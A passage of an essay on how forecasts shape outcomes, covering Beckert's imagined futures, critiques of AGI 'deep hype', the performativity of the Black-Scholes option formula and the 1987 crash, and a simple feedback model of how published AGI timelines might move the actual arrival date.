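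People can also use expectations against one another, in what Beckert calls a "politics of expectations". Employers who oppose a minimum wage forecast that it will cause unemployment, and central banks choose their words carefully because traders who believe them will adjust prices. In 2008 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, publicly guaranteed bank deposits. Savers who believed the guarantee had no reason to withdraw their money, so the government was less likely to have to honour it.

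Some expectations fulfil themselves. In 1997 investors took a crisis in Thailand as a sign of trouble elsewhere in Asia and withdrew money from countries such as Korea, whose economies were very different. The withdrawals then caused the trouble the investors had feared. The expectation probably needed some basis in fact to fulfil itself, and Korea did owe more in short-term foreign debt than it held in reserves. An investor can act on an expectation without sharing it, as long as she thinks others do. Someone who doubts that AGI is near may buy shares in an AI company because she expects more optimistic investors to buy after her.

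Beckert's clearest cases of self-fulfilment involve prices and flows of money. If enough investors expect the price of gold to rise, they buy it and the price rises. Belief has less effect on whether a technology works, as with the Dutch membranes, and Beckert accepts that technologies often don't turn out as their promoters imagined.

### How firms make a future look credible

Firms have standard methods of producing imagined futures, which Beckert calls "instruments of imagination". They include strategic plans, technology projections, market research and business plans. The most mathematical is the discounted cash flow model, which converts money a firm expects in the future into a value today. A payment C that arrives in t years, discounted at a yearly rate r, is worth

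C / (1 + r)^t

today. Suppose a company expects AGI to bring it a single payment of $10 billion, and discounts at 10% a year. If the payment comes in fifteen years, it is worth about $2.4 billion now. If it comes in five years, it is worth about $6.2 billion. A manager who shortens the timeline by ten years has made the project 2.6 times as valuable without learning anything new about the technology.

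The formula is exact, but the firm has to assume the payment and the date. It can multiply the result by a probability of success, perhaps the industry average for past projects, but then it treats a unique project as one of a series. Beckert calls such calculations "tranquilizers" because they calm people who would otherwise be too worried to act, but they can also cause worry. As he notes, managers can change the assumptions and see how the expected profit changes. A manager who finds that a project loses most of its value if AGI arrives ten years later than assumed has good reason to be less calm than before.

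Business plans combine such figures with a story. Their writers compare the new firm to a successful one, present it as part of a general trend or quote a respected supporter. Founders presenting a plan to investors tend to talk as if the future had already happened. Beckert cites research that founders rarely consult the plan once they have the money, which suggests that its main purpose is to persuade. Still, a founder may learn something from working out her costs for the plan.

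Some organisations produce expectations for others to use. Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and a poor rating can make borrowing more expensive and default more likely. After many of their ratings proved wrong in the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies defended themselves by saying ratings were only "opinions". They had a legal motive for saying so, but Beckert takes their defence as support for his view that people can only imagine the future of something so complex.

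An imagined future seems more credible when it fits the known facts, when its authors used a respected method and when the person presenting it has authority. It also helps if the story appeals to hopes for a better society, as stories about renewable energy do. These factors probably matter, but in 2021 Beckert still said that more research was needed on what makes an imagined future credible. This is a serious gap, because his theory relies mainly on credibility to explain why investors act. If we can tell that a story was credible only because investors acted on it, its credibility doesn't explain why they acted.

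### Power, booms and busts

The historian Jenny Andersson thinks that Beckert makes the future sound too open. In *The power of the future*, a review of his 2016 book on the subject, she objects that forecasts are often statements of what "will be" rather than stories of "what if", and that people with a lot of resources back them. Before the financial crisis, for example, forecasts that understated risk allowed it to grow. Andersson says that Beckert pays too little attention to these forecasts, and that he generally emphasises how expectations stabilise an economy and plays down how they can wreck it. She also points out that some things about the future, such as climate change, are known well enough, and that companies have sometimes deliberately spread doubt about them.

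Beckert's later work partly answers this. In the 2019 article he calls control over visions of the future one of the most important tools of power, and in 2021 he argues that large organisations can shape events to match their forecasts because they have the money, staff and expertise to do so. But if a company forecasts a technology and then builds it with its own money, the forecast may have been just an announcement of what it was going to do anyway. By Biggs's test, the forecast had an effect only if the company, or someone whose help it needed, would have acted differently without it. For AGI, such an effect is more plausible when a laboratory has to persuade outside investors than when it can pay for everything from existing profits.

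Another worry is that Beckert's theory can explain anything that happens in a market. If investors spend heavily, he can say they found a story credible, and if they panic, he can say it lost credibility. He writes that crises occur when expectations suddenly appear unreliable, usually because people reinterpret old information. If so, even someone with all the available information the day before a crash couldn't have used the theory to predict it.

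Beckert could reply that he is describing a mechanism, not trying to time the market. An explanation of why people panic in theatres is useful even if we can't use it to predict which theatre will be next. His theory also has at least one testable consequence, that investment should sometimes change when the story changes but the underlying facts don't. Correia and colleagues could use American banks' published accounts to predict failures that involved runs, which should make us cautious about how often this happens. A crash after an AI boom would not by itself confirm the theory, because investors might have learned that the technology earned less than they had hoped.

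### "Deep hype" about AGI

Several scholars have applied these ideas to AGI, mostly by reading what its promoters write and say. The most direct extension of Beckert is *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves of the Open University of Catalonia. It examines statements and documents from leading figures in AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The paper is theoretical and gives no rule for which statements to include, so it can illustrate an idea but can't show how common the statements are.

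Ordinary hype promises a particular product fairly soon, and people lose interest if it disappoints. Deep hype, as Belsunces Gonçalves defines it, is long-lasting overpromising in which promoters describe a transformation of civilisation in a future too vague for anyone to check the promise now. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it. Four concern the technology itself, namely what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics.

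The uncertainty about money is one example. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by whether it had generated at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet that standard without matching people at most intellectual tasks, or match them and fail to meet it. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that fears about survival attract attention and money in much the same way as hopes do, because a warning that AGI could kill everyone also implies that AGI is possible and extremely powerful.

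Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", meaning an imagined technology that people don't recognise as imagined because scientists and engineers present it. This adds to Beckert's theory by explaining where fictional expectations get some of their credibility. But the paper repeatedly treats AGI as technically infeasible, and at one point gives this as the reason it counts as a fiction. Nobody can now assume that AGI is infeasible, because AI systems proved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, and Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This doesn't mean that AGI has arrived. Beckert's definition avoids the problem because it allows fictional expectations to come true.

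The claim that nobody can check the promises also needs qualifying. The paper's own examples include a 2011 estimate by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and one by Hassabis that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030. Anyone can compare these with events within a few years, if the forecasters don't change the definition. Promises that AI will help humanity colonise the galaxy are much closer to deep hype.

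Belsunces Gonçalves also argues, on weaker evidence, that deep hype serves a political programme hostile to democratic regulation. The paper discusses Altman, who warned the US Senate about AGI's dangers, the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposes regulation, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down the development of advanced AI. It treats all three as contributing to the same programme. If calls for more regulation and calls for less both support the theory, it is hard to imagine a public statement about AGI that would count against it.

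### Two essays by heads of laboratories

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about a thousand words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about ten times as long). Barkett used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how a writer's word choices and omissions support the writer's authority, and found four rhetorical moves in both essays.

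| Move | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: the author distances himself from hype, then makes sweeping predictions | Admits in one sentence that the story won't be entirely positive | Criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts doubled lifespans and cures for most diseases |
| Teleological naturalization: AGI appears as the next step in history | Places an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages | Says AI will take humanity faster to where it was "already headed" |
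| Qualified acknowledgment: the author concedes a risk, but it doesn't change the conclusion | Mentions lost jobs, but has no fear that people will run out of things to do | Discusses five limits on what intelligence can achieve, but keeps very optimistic figures |
| Implicit indispensability: the firm seems necessary, though the author doesn't say so | Leaves out competitors, revenue and investors | Leaves them out too, and hardly mentions Anthropic |

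Barkett finds this similarity surprising, because the two firms compete and have reason to sound different. Barkett concludes that the moves come at least partly from the firms' shared position. Each is building a technology it describes as momentous, does work that few outsiders can judge, and has to explain why a private company should be in charge.

The match is less close than it looks in the table. Amodei does disclaim the role of prophet, but in the sentence that Barkett counts as Altman's self-exemption, Altman only admits that there are risks, which is hard to distinguish from a qualified acknowledgment. Amodei's five limits also seem to affect his forecast, since they are part of why he expects AI to speed up biology about tenfold and not a thousandfold. There are other explanations for the remaining similarities. Barkett mentions imitation and shared market pressures, and Amodei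 worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Optimistic essays for the general public may also tend to sound alike whatever their subject. Comparing the AGI essays with essays by the heads of, say, fusion or biotechnology companies would help show whether the similarities are specific to AGI.

Barkett states that the method doesn't reveal how readers responded. All studies of this kind share this limit, because reading texts shows what people promised but not what those promises caused. Investors may have funded OpenAI because Altman's vision inspired them, or because they had used ChatGPT and looked at its sales. Altman may also have written what he thought investors already believed. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know what investors thought before and after they read such promises, and what similar investors did without reading them.

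### Transformationalists and sceptics

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) read authors in the argument about AGI from the 1980s onwards and sorted them into two camps. "Transformationalists", such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Altman, believe that AI will profoundly change society. "Skeptics", such as the philosopher John Searle and the economist Daron Acemoglu, doubt that it can or will. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is likely.

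Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, trace the disagreement to three questions: whether something non-biological can be intelligent and how we would know, how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology, and whether technological progress will speed up, stay steady or slow down. They argue that science can't settle these questions, so technical experts have less of an advantage than they seem to. One of their examples shows how much a forecast depends on the choice of curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, believes growth normally follows an S-shape and levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stop at about 72% of people. It has since reached about 92% in the United States.

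Their sharp line between technical and philosophical questions is hard to maintain. If AGI means matching people at nearly all intellectual tasks, we can test a machine on those tasks without deciding whether it is "really" intelligent. Acemoglu argued in 2024 that AI which learns from humans would not outperform them, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 are direct evidence against this. Predictions about the speed of progress over the next twenty years are much harder to test, and here the two camps probably rely on different views of history.

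Surveys of experts have the same problem. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used such surveys, rather than Kurzweil's curves, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that many of the respondents came from conferences the organisers had run themselves, and may already have accepted similar ideas. A reader who sees only the median date can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from a story the respondents had all heard.

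Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. Each wants to get there first, so each spends more, and the spending brings AGI nearer. This mechanism is plausible, but they have no evidence of how large its effect is, because they studied arguments and not budgets. Competitors might also race without thinking AGI inevitable. A company that gave it a one in ten chance could still spend heavily if it expected the winner to take most of the market, and persuading that company that AGI isn't inevitable would hardly slow it down.

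## When does using a model make the model more accurate?

Financial markets offer better evidence of a prediction's effects than essays by AGI's promoters do, because a model can imply an exact price, which can be compared with the price an exchange records. In 1973 economists published a formula for pricing stock options, and traders began using it the same year. Market prices were well above the formula's at first, then matched them closely for about a decade, and moved away after the crash of October 1987. Sociologists and philosophers still disagree about how much the formula described the market and how much it changed it.

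### From wedding vows to finance

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in the 1950s that people use some sentences to do things rather than describe them. Someone who says "I apologise" is making an apology, not reporting one. Austin called such sentences performative. They are neither true nor false, but they can fail. For example, a couple who exchange vows aren't married if one of them already has a spouse or the person conducting the ceremony has no authority to do so.

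In 1998 the French sociologist Michel Callon applied the idea to economics, in which he included practices such as accounting and marketing as well as the academic subject. He claimed that economics shapes the economy instead of observing it from outside. In Chile, for example, economists trained by Milton Friedman and his colleagues in Chicago helped General Pinochet's government rebuild the economy on free-market lines. They changed the economy, but it doesn't follow that their theories described it better afterwards.

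The British sociologist Barry Barnes studied facts that exist because people believe in them. A banknote is money because people accept it as payment, and each person accepts it because they expect others to. In *The Scottish Verdict*, the sociologist Kieran Healy (2006) explains that Barnes extended Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy to beliefs that aren't false. In Merton's parable, a rumour ruins a sound bank, but a sound bank also stays open partly because its depositors think it is sound.

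Donald MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, a history of modern finance theory, combined these ideas in a classification with four categories:

- Generic performativity: market participants, regulators or others outside the university use an aspect of economics, such as a theory, model, concept, procedure or data set.
- Effective performativity: this use has an effect on economic processes.
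- Barnesian performativity: this use makes economic processes more like the way economics depicts them.
- Counterperformativity: this use makes economic processes less like the way economics depicts them.

Every Barnesian or counterperformative case is also effective, and every effective case is also generic. The categories therefore match the three claims made by calling a forecast self-fulfilling: that people use it, that using it has an effect, and that the effect makes the forecast more accurate rather than less.

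People can use a theory without it having any effect. Game theorists became famous for helping to design the American government's auctions of radio spectrum, but the critics Philip Mirowski and Edward Nik-Khah suggest that the results would have been much the same without the game theorists' help. A theory can also have effects that don't make it more accurate. The Capital Asset Pricing Model relates a share's expected return to how strongly the share moves with the whole market. It gave investors a new way to judge fund managers, but Healy reports that using it hasn't improved its fit with the data. The model did become slightly more accurate in one respect. It implies that all investors hold the same mixture of risky assets, which was plainly false but became a little less so as more people bought index funds.

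### Models that work on people who doubt them

MacKenzie gives three reasons for not using the older phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy", which Biggs would use. He wants a term that presents these cases as part of a more general process, in which economics becomes part of the equipment that markets run on. He also thinks "prophecy" suggests a belief in somebody's head, whereas people can build a model into software, rules and routines. Finally, Merton's phrase implies that something has gone wrong, because a false or arbitrary belief has come true. MacKenzie doesn't think the option formula was arbitrary.

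The point about software and rules matters most for forecasts. Suppose a bank's computer system uses a model to limit how much risk each trader may take. A trader who thinks the model is nonsense still can't exceed her limit, and a new colleague may obey it without knowing the model exists. Biggs's causal sequence starts with a belief. Here somebody had to trust the model enough to install it, but after that it can keep having effects even if nobody believes it.

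*The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, 2025), a review that MacKenzie co-wrote, describes research on American law schools with a similar result. Administrators changed their schools' practices to rise in published rankings, although no one involved really believed that the rankings measured quality. Similarly, if a company wrote "AGI by 2030" into its construction schedule, its contractors would build data centres by that date whatever they thought of AGI. A law that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute can also stay in force after people lose confidence in the forecasts behind it. These effects would not show up in a survey that asked people whether they believed a forecast.

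### What an option is worth

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price on (or sometimes before) a fixed date. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 in a month, and the interest rate is zero. The option lets its holder buy the share for 100 at the end of the month. If the share rises, the option is worth 20, because the holder can buy at 100 and sell at 120. If the share falls, the holder lets the option lapse and gets nothing.

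It may seem that we need to know how likely a rise is before we can price the option. We don't, because anyone can copy the option by buying two thirds of a share and borrowing 60:

| | Share rises to 120 | Share falls to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of two thirds of a share | 80 | 60 |
| Repayment of the loan | −60 | −60 |
| Total | 20 | 0 |
| Payoff of the option | 20 | 0 |

Two thirds of a share costs 66.67. The investor borrows 60 of this, so she needs 6.67 of her own money. Since this "replicating portfolio" pays exactly what the option does, the option should also cost 6.67. An optimist who thinks a rise is 90% likely expects the option to pay 18 on average, but she still shouldn't pay more than 6.67 for it, because the portfolio gives her the same payoffs for that price.

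Now suppose that a respected economist publishes a mistaken formula that gives half the right value, and everyone starts selling the option at 3.33. An alert trader can do the following:

1. She buys the option for 3.33.
2. She borrows two thirds of a share from its owner and sells it for 66.67, promising to return it in a month.
3. She lends out 60, which leaves her with 3.33.
4. If the share rises, she receives 20 from the option and 60 from the loan, which is just enough to buy back two thirds of a share for 80. If it falls, she receives 60 from the loan and buys it back for 60.

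She keeps the 3.33 in either case and has taken no risk. Other traders will do the same with as many options as they can buy, until the people selling at 3.33 have lost so much that they raise their price or go out of business. MacKenzie therefore rejects what he calls the "crude claim" that any formula could have made itself true if important enough people had proposed it. A formula that gave half or double the right value might have been popular for a while, but its users would have lost too much money to keep using it.

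The economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the son of the sociologist) extended this argument from two possible share prices to prices that change continuously. The replicating portfolio then has to change continuously too. They assumed that trading costs nothing, that investors can freely borrow money and shares, and that an investor's own trades don't move prices. They also assumed that share prices follow a "lognormal random walk", in which each percentage change is independent of the last and very large changes are extremely rare. For the simplest kind of call option their result is

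C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

C is the option's value, S the share price, K the "strike price" at which the holder may buy, T the time left in years and r the interest rate. N(x) is the probability that a quantity with a standard bell-curve distribution is below x. The formula has the same structure as the example, but N(d₁) of a share replaces the two thirds of a share, and the rest of the expression replaces the loan.

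The remaining symbol, σ, is the share's volatility, or how widely its price fluctuates over a year. A trader can look up all the other inputs but has to estimate this one. She can also work backwards from an option's market price to the volatility that would produce it. For a three-month option with a strike price of 100 on a share that costs 100, with interest at zero, the formula gives a value of 3.99 if the volatility is 20% and 5.98 if it is 30%. So if the option sells for 5.98, its "implied volatility" is 30%.

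This gives researchers a way to test the model. Volatility is a property of the share, so if the model is right, options on that share with different strike prices all have the same implied volatility, and a graph of implied volatility against strike price is a flat line.

### Chicago, 1973 to 1987

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first exchange devoted entirely to options, opened on 26 April 1973. Mathew Gladstein, who worked for an investment bank, had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices for the opening. On the first day, market prices were 30 to 40 percent higher. MacKenzie and Bamford recount in *Counterperformativity* that Gladstein telephoned Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked and told him the model was right. Gladstein then ran down the hall to ask his firm for more money, so that he could sell options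 at what he now thought were inflated prices. If enough traders do this, their selling pushes market prices down towards the model's.

Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices to carry onto the trading floor. The instructions explained how to "spread", which meant finding two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buying the one with the lower volatility because it was relatively cheap, and selling the other. The formula let traders compare dozens of different contracts on one share on a single scale, and it also changed how they talked. At O'Connor and Associates, a Chicago options firm, a manager would tell the morning meeting that the firm needed to buy more volatility.

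The Black-Scholes formula also helped make options respectable. One regulator had compared them to marijuana and thalidomide, and many people thought buying them was gambling. Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, credited Black and Scholes's work with ending the association with gambling. Respectability probably helped the market grow, but it didn't directly affect whether the formula's prices were right.

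*Adventures in Financeland*, a review of MacKenzie's book, describes three phases in how well the formula fit market prices. From 1973 to 1976, market prices differed substantially from the model's. The fit was excellent from 1976 to the summer of 1987 and has been poor since the autumn of 1987.

The financial economist Mark Rubinstein, who had traded options himself, ran the most thorough early tests. He used the exchange's own transaction records for its 30 most active classes of option from August 1976 to August 1978. Even these didn't give him a single market price to compare with the model. Once, while shares in Polaroid stayed at $37.50, the same option sold for $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50. Rubinstein therefore used weighted averages. He also left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, because he thought leftover orders and traders trying to reduce the deposits they owed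 distorted prices then. These decisions were sensible, but they relied on a view of what normal trading looked like. The results broadly fit the model, with roughly the flat line it predicted.

MacKenzie noticed that Rubinstein was testing for the same price discrepancies that spreaders traded on. Traders with Black's sheets looked for options whose implied volatility was out of line, and they brought these options back into line by buying the cheap ones and selling the expensive ones. When Rubinstein later looked for such options, he found few. The model may have passed his test partly because traders using it had removed the discrepancies that would have counted against it. This is the book's strongest evidence for Barnesian performativity, because it connects a particular use of the model to the particular feature of prices that Rubinstein tested.

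### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall ever. The broader S&P 500 index fell about 20%, and the price of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the index later at a set price, fell 29%. Rubinstein and another economist calculated that if prices followed a lognormal random walk, the probability of the fall in futures was 10⁻¹⁶⁰, so small that it would not be expected even once in the history of the universe.

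One suspected cause was portfolio insurance, which the economist Hayne Leland devised in 1976 from the theory behind the formula. Suppose an investor owns the share from the earlier example and wants to be sure of having at least 100 at the end of the month. If she sells a third of the share and adds 6.67 of her own money, she has two thirds of a share and 40 in cash. This will be worth 120 if the share rises and 100 if it falls, so she has insured herself without needing anyone to sell her an option. But real prices move constantly, so she has to keep adjusting, and the lower the price goes, the more she has to sell.

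This works well for one investor. By 1987 many large institutions were doing it, often adjusting their positions every day. When prices fell they all had to sell, their sales pushed prices down further, and the procedure required them to sell even more. Traders call this a "gamma trap", where gamma is the rate at which the necessary hedge changes as the price moves. The model assumed that an investor's trades don't affect prices and that one fall doesn't make another more likely. Once enough people used the model, both assumptions became false. The trader who handled futures for Leland's firm told his bosses that if he made all the sales the procedure required, prices might "go to zero".

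That night the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where these futures traded, had to collect about twenty times as much from the losing side as on a normal day. In the morning it was still $400 million short, and its bank agreed to cover the gap three minutes before trading was due to start.

The crash may therefore be an example of counterperformativity, but MacKenzie concludes that it seems impossible to determine how much portfolio insurance worsened it. If share prices would have fallen just as far without portfolio insurance, the crash showed that the model's assumptions were wrong, but using the model did not make them wrong.

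The flat line disappeared after the crash. Options that protect against a large fall became expensive compared with the formula's prices, and the graph of implied volatility has sloped or curved ever since, a pattern called the "volatility skew". Traders no longer trade at the prices the model originally gave, but it still affects what they do, because they quote implied volatilities and price new products by working out what it would cost to copy them.

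### Gamed models and deliberate pessimism

MacKenzie and Bamford describe two other ways that using a model can make it less accurate. One contributed to the banking crisis of 2007–08. Credit-rating agencies published the software they used to rate bundles of mortgages and other loans. Riskier loans pay more interest, so banks searched for the bundle that paid the most and still got a high rating, which in practice was the riskiest one that qualified. In 2006 the agency Standard & Poor's made assumptions about defaults on securities built from risky mortgages. The assumptions looked reasonable given past experience, but that experience came from a time when nobody was choosing loans to suit the software, and the actual default rates were around a hundred times higher than assumed.

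The other way is deliberate, as when the Options Clearing Corporation changed its risk model. The corporation stands between the buyer and the seller of every option traded on an American exchange, and it requires deposits in case either side can't pay. If its model treats crashes as almost impossible, a crash makes the estimated risk jump, and the corporation has to demand much more money from traders who are already in trouble. Their attempts to raise it can make the crash worse. The corporation therefore switched to a model in which extreme price changes are fairly common, so that its demands would stay steadier when one occurred. It assumed more danger in order to make the market safer, and people who publish warnings often hope for a similar effect.

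### How much did the formula cause?

MacKenzie compares prices and market conditions before and after people adopted a model. If they moved closer to the model, that is consistent with Barnesian performativity, but he admits it isn't proof, since something else may have moved them. He also says it would be naive to expect a definite answer.

The Chicago exchange opened in 1973, the same year the formula was published, so the exchange itself could have brought prices closer to the formula's. Before then, brokers sold options on individually arranged terms that customers found hard to compare, and they usually charged far too much. The exchange introduced standard contracts and let professional traders compete to sell them, which alone should have lowered prices. Over the following years, trading costs also fell and borrowing became easier, so the model's assumptions became less unrealistic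 for reasons that had little to do with the model. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) therefore attributes the theory's success both to changes in the market and to traders' use of the theory.

A comparison over a much longer period helps to separate these causes. Mixon (2009) compared modern option prices with nineteenth-century ones and found that the biggest change was a sharp fall in implied volatility relative to how much share prices actually fluctuated, which means options became cheaper for the risk they covered. This happened as soon as the Chicago exchange opened, when few traders can have been using the formula, so competition probably explains much of the fall in the general level of option prices.

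Mixon found that the skew existed in the nineteenth century, long before the crash of 1987. If option prices normally have a skew, the years without one were the exception, and in those years traders were using the formula to remove differences in implied volatility. That fits MacKenzie's account well. But Mixon concludes that neither models nor exchanges fundamentally changed how people price options, and the skew may have returned because the crash reminded traders that prices can collapse. On the Chicago evidence, the formula probably flattened the skew for about a decade, but its effect on the level of prices is much less certain.

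Option pricing is also a single case, and it wasn't chosen at random. MacKenzie (2003) says in *An Equation and its Worlds* that he picked it partly because it looked like a plausible example. The case shows that using a model can make it more accurate, but not how often this happens. Healy reviewed the four bodies of finance theory in the 2006 book and found strong evidence of Barnesian performativity only for the option formula.

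### Is "performative" the wrong word?

The philosopher Uskali Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that this has little to do with Austin. In the right circumstances, saying "I promise" is itself the act of promising, not a cause of it. But when an economist publishes a formula, other people have to learn it, trust it, program it and trade on it, and their actions then cause prices to change.

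Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from the effects of saying it. If a man tells a woman that he will shoot her, his saying so is itself a threat, and it may also alarm her. Mäki thinks that economics influences markets only in the way that threats cause alarm. He adds that if such influence counts as performing, we would have to say that physics performs bridges, because engineers use physics and it affects what they build. Barnesian performativity is also a matter of degree, since it requires only that prices move somewhat closer to the model, whereas someone who promises to pay 100 euros has promised exactly 100.

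MacKenzie and Bamford accept Mäki's central point. They write that traders who use the Black–Scholes formula are not like a king who makes a man an outlaw by calling him one, and that their own work is about cause and effect. So Mäki is right about the word "performativity", but he doesn't challenge the historical claim, and he says explicitly that he is not discussing the evidence.

The term "performativity" can still mislead people. Unal and colleagues found 6,741 publications that used it, on subjects from gender to geography, and they worry about stretching the concept too far. Their own definition counts any act of describing people, devices, networks or other descriptions as performative if it affects one of these. By that standard almost every influential forecast is performative, including one that makes itself false. Asking what a forecast caused is safer. When a laboratory tells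 investors it will build AGI by 2030, the statement is itself a promise, but making it doesn't build any part of AGI.

### Did the market resist, or was the formula right?

In *On Performativity* (2017), the historian of economics Nicolas Brisset denies that the option model ever became self-fulfilling. He regards the 1987 crash as proof that financial markets never fitted the model's underlying theory. His argument is convincing for share prices. Traders could use the formula every day for ten years without making crashes any less likely, and the assumption that crashes almost never happen was wrong throughout. The argument is less convincing for option prices, which matched the formula fairly well during those years. MacKenzie had already written in 2003 that the theory did not make itself "wholly or permanently true".

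The disagreement is mostly about how much of a theory has to come true. An option's price is whatever traders agree to pay, so it can follow their beliefs closely. Whether share prices suddenly collapse depends on many other things, including the actions of people who have never heard of the formula. In the case of the Dutch membranes, belief could likewise create a research field but not better filters.

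Healy instead criticizes MacKenzie for saying too little about the formula being right. He compares the formula to a trick that lets a player win a game every time. Once everybody knows the trick, people play differently and the game changes, but the trick worked before it was widely known. He thinks the formula was likewise a real discovery about how to make money under the rules of these markets. Gladstein's story supports this, because he expected to profit from the market's disagreement with the formula. If the formula had been arbitrary, he would have lost money and stopped using it. Healy doesn't conclude that the formula was simply true, since its fit later got worse. On the general thesis, Healy thinks MacKenzie's judgment of his own evidence leans towards "not proven", a verdict Scottish juries can give when they are neither convinced of guilt nor willing to declare innocence.

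MacKenzie's example of the formula that gives half the right value shows that his view is close to Healy's. Both think a formula had to be nearly right before traders' use of it could bring prices closer to it. The management scholars Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss argue more generally that objective reality and human nature limit which theories can become self-fulfilling. The limit is unusually clear for options, because the cost of the replicating portfolio shows roughly how far a price can stray before somebody profits by correcting it.

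When an option's price differed from the formula, a trader could make money within days by reducing the difference. AGI timelines have no such mechanism. If a forecast gives 2030 and the laboratories are on course for 2035, somebody has to solve the remaining technical problems sooner to make the forecast true, and may go bankrupt trying even if the forecast was nearly right. A bad timeline can also stay in use longer than a bad option formula, because people who rely on it may not discover their losses until the date has passed.

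## How much of a forecast's accuracy can come from its own influence?

Publishing a forecast for AGI may move its actual arrival only part of the way toward the predicted date. A simple model helps show when that is enough for the forecast to come true.

Let T be the wait for AGI that a forecast announces, in years, and let A(T) be the actual wait once people have reacted to the forecast. The simplest assumption is a straight line:

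A(T) = a + bT

Here b is the feedback strength, the number of years the actual date moves when the published forecast moves by one year. All the numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows a or b for AGI.

### Moving the date without hitting it

| Assumed response | Actual wait after a forecast of 5 years | Actual wait after a forecast of 20 years | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|---|
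| A = 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A = 6 + 0.4T | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| A = T | 5 | 20 | Any |
| A = 16 − 0.6T | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| A = 2 + T | 7 | 22 | None |

If A = 12, b is zero, and AGI takes 12 years whatever anyone publishes, even if people quote the forecast. If A = T, a is zero and b is one, so every forecast fulfils itself. This can't be true of AGI for all values of T, since a forecast of one week would then produce AGI in a week.

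If a forecast of T years leads to an actual wait of A = 6 + 0.4T years, a forecast of 5 years leads to a wait of 8, and a forecast of 20 leads to a wait of 14. Publishing the shorter forecast instead of the longer one brings AGI six years nearer, but both forecasts are wrong. Only a forecast of 10 years comes true. A forecaster who knows how people will react can find it by revising before she publishes. She starts with 5 and works out that publishing 5 would lead to 8, publishing 8 to 9.2, and publishing 9.2 to 9.68. Each revision cuts the distance from 10 by 60%. For any rule of the form A = a + bT, the forecast that comes true is a/(1 − b), provided that b isn't 1.

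With A = 16 − 0.6T, the feedback is negative. A forecast of 5 years leads to a wait of 13, perhaps because alarmed governments restrict the research, so the forecast is self-defeating. A forecast of 10 years also comes true in this case, so we can't tell from a correct forecast how strong the feedback is, or even its direction. If A = 2 + T, AGI always arrives two years later than forecast, and a forecaster who adds two years to correct the error delays AGI by another two.

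### The same forecast, published and unpublished

To apply the counterfactual test, we need to know what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast. People would still have had some expectation about when AGI would arrive, so we can't use a, the wait if everyone expected AGI immediately.

Suppose AGI takes A = 6 + 0.4T years when people expect it in T years, and that without a new forecast they would expect it in 20 years, so it would take 14. A laboratory publishes a forecast of 5 years, everyone believes it, and AGI takes 8. The forecast is wrong by three years, but it would have been wrong by nine if the laboratory had kept it secret, so its influence removed six years of error. If the laboratory had published 10 years instead, the forecast would have been exactly right, and keeping it secret would have made it wrong by four years. But if people already expected AGI in 10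 years, that forecast would be exactly right whether or not the laboratory published it, and none of its accuracy would come from its own influence.

Positive feedback can even make a correct forecast wrong. Suppose people expect AGI in 15 years, and the investment this prompts puts it on course to arrive in 12. A forecaster works this out and publishes 12. People now expect AGI sooner, so they invest more, and it arrives in 10.8 years. Because the forecast was earlier than general opinion, it brought the date forward, away from the 12 years that would otherwise have been correct.

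### What a and b would mean for AGI

Roughly, a represents the part of the wait that expectations can't remove, such as the time needed to solve some research problems however many people work on them, and the years needed to build power stations. The feedback strength b represents the net effect of everything people do differently because of the forecast. Sarma and colleagues describe how optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent, which may speed up development, but can also provoke regulation, which may slow it. A value of b near zero could therefore mean that nobody reacts, or that two strong reactions cancel out.

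A straight line is at best an approximation over a limited range, because b need not be the same at every date. Moving a forecast from 40 years to 30 may change little, because few investors plan that far ahead. Moving it from 10 years to 5 could change a lot. Moving it from 2 years to 1 may again have little effect, because nobody can build a chip factory in the time left. The value of b also depends on who publishes the forecast and how many people believe it. One blogger's forecast might have a b of almost zero even if a shift in the whole industry's expectations would move the date by years.

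### Can a public forecast be correct at all?

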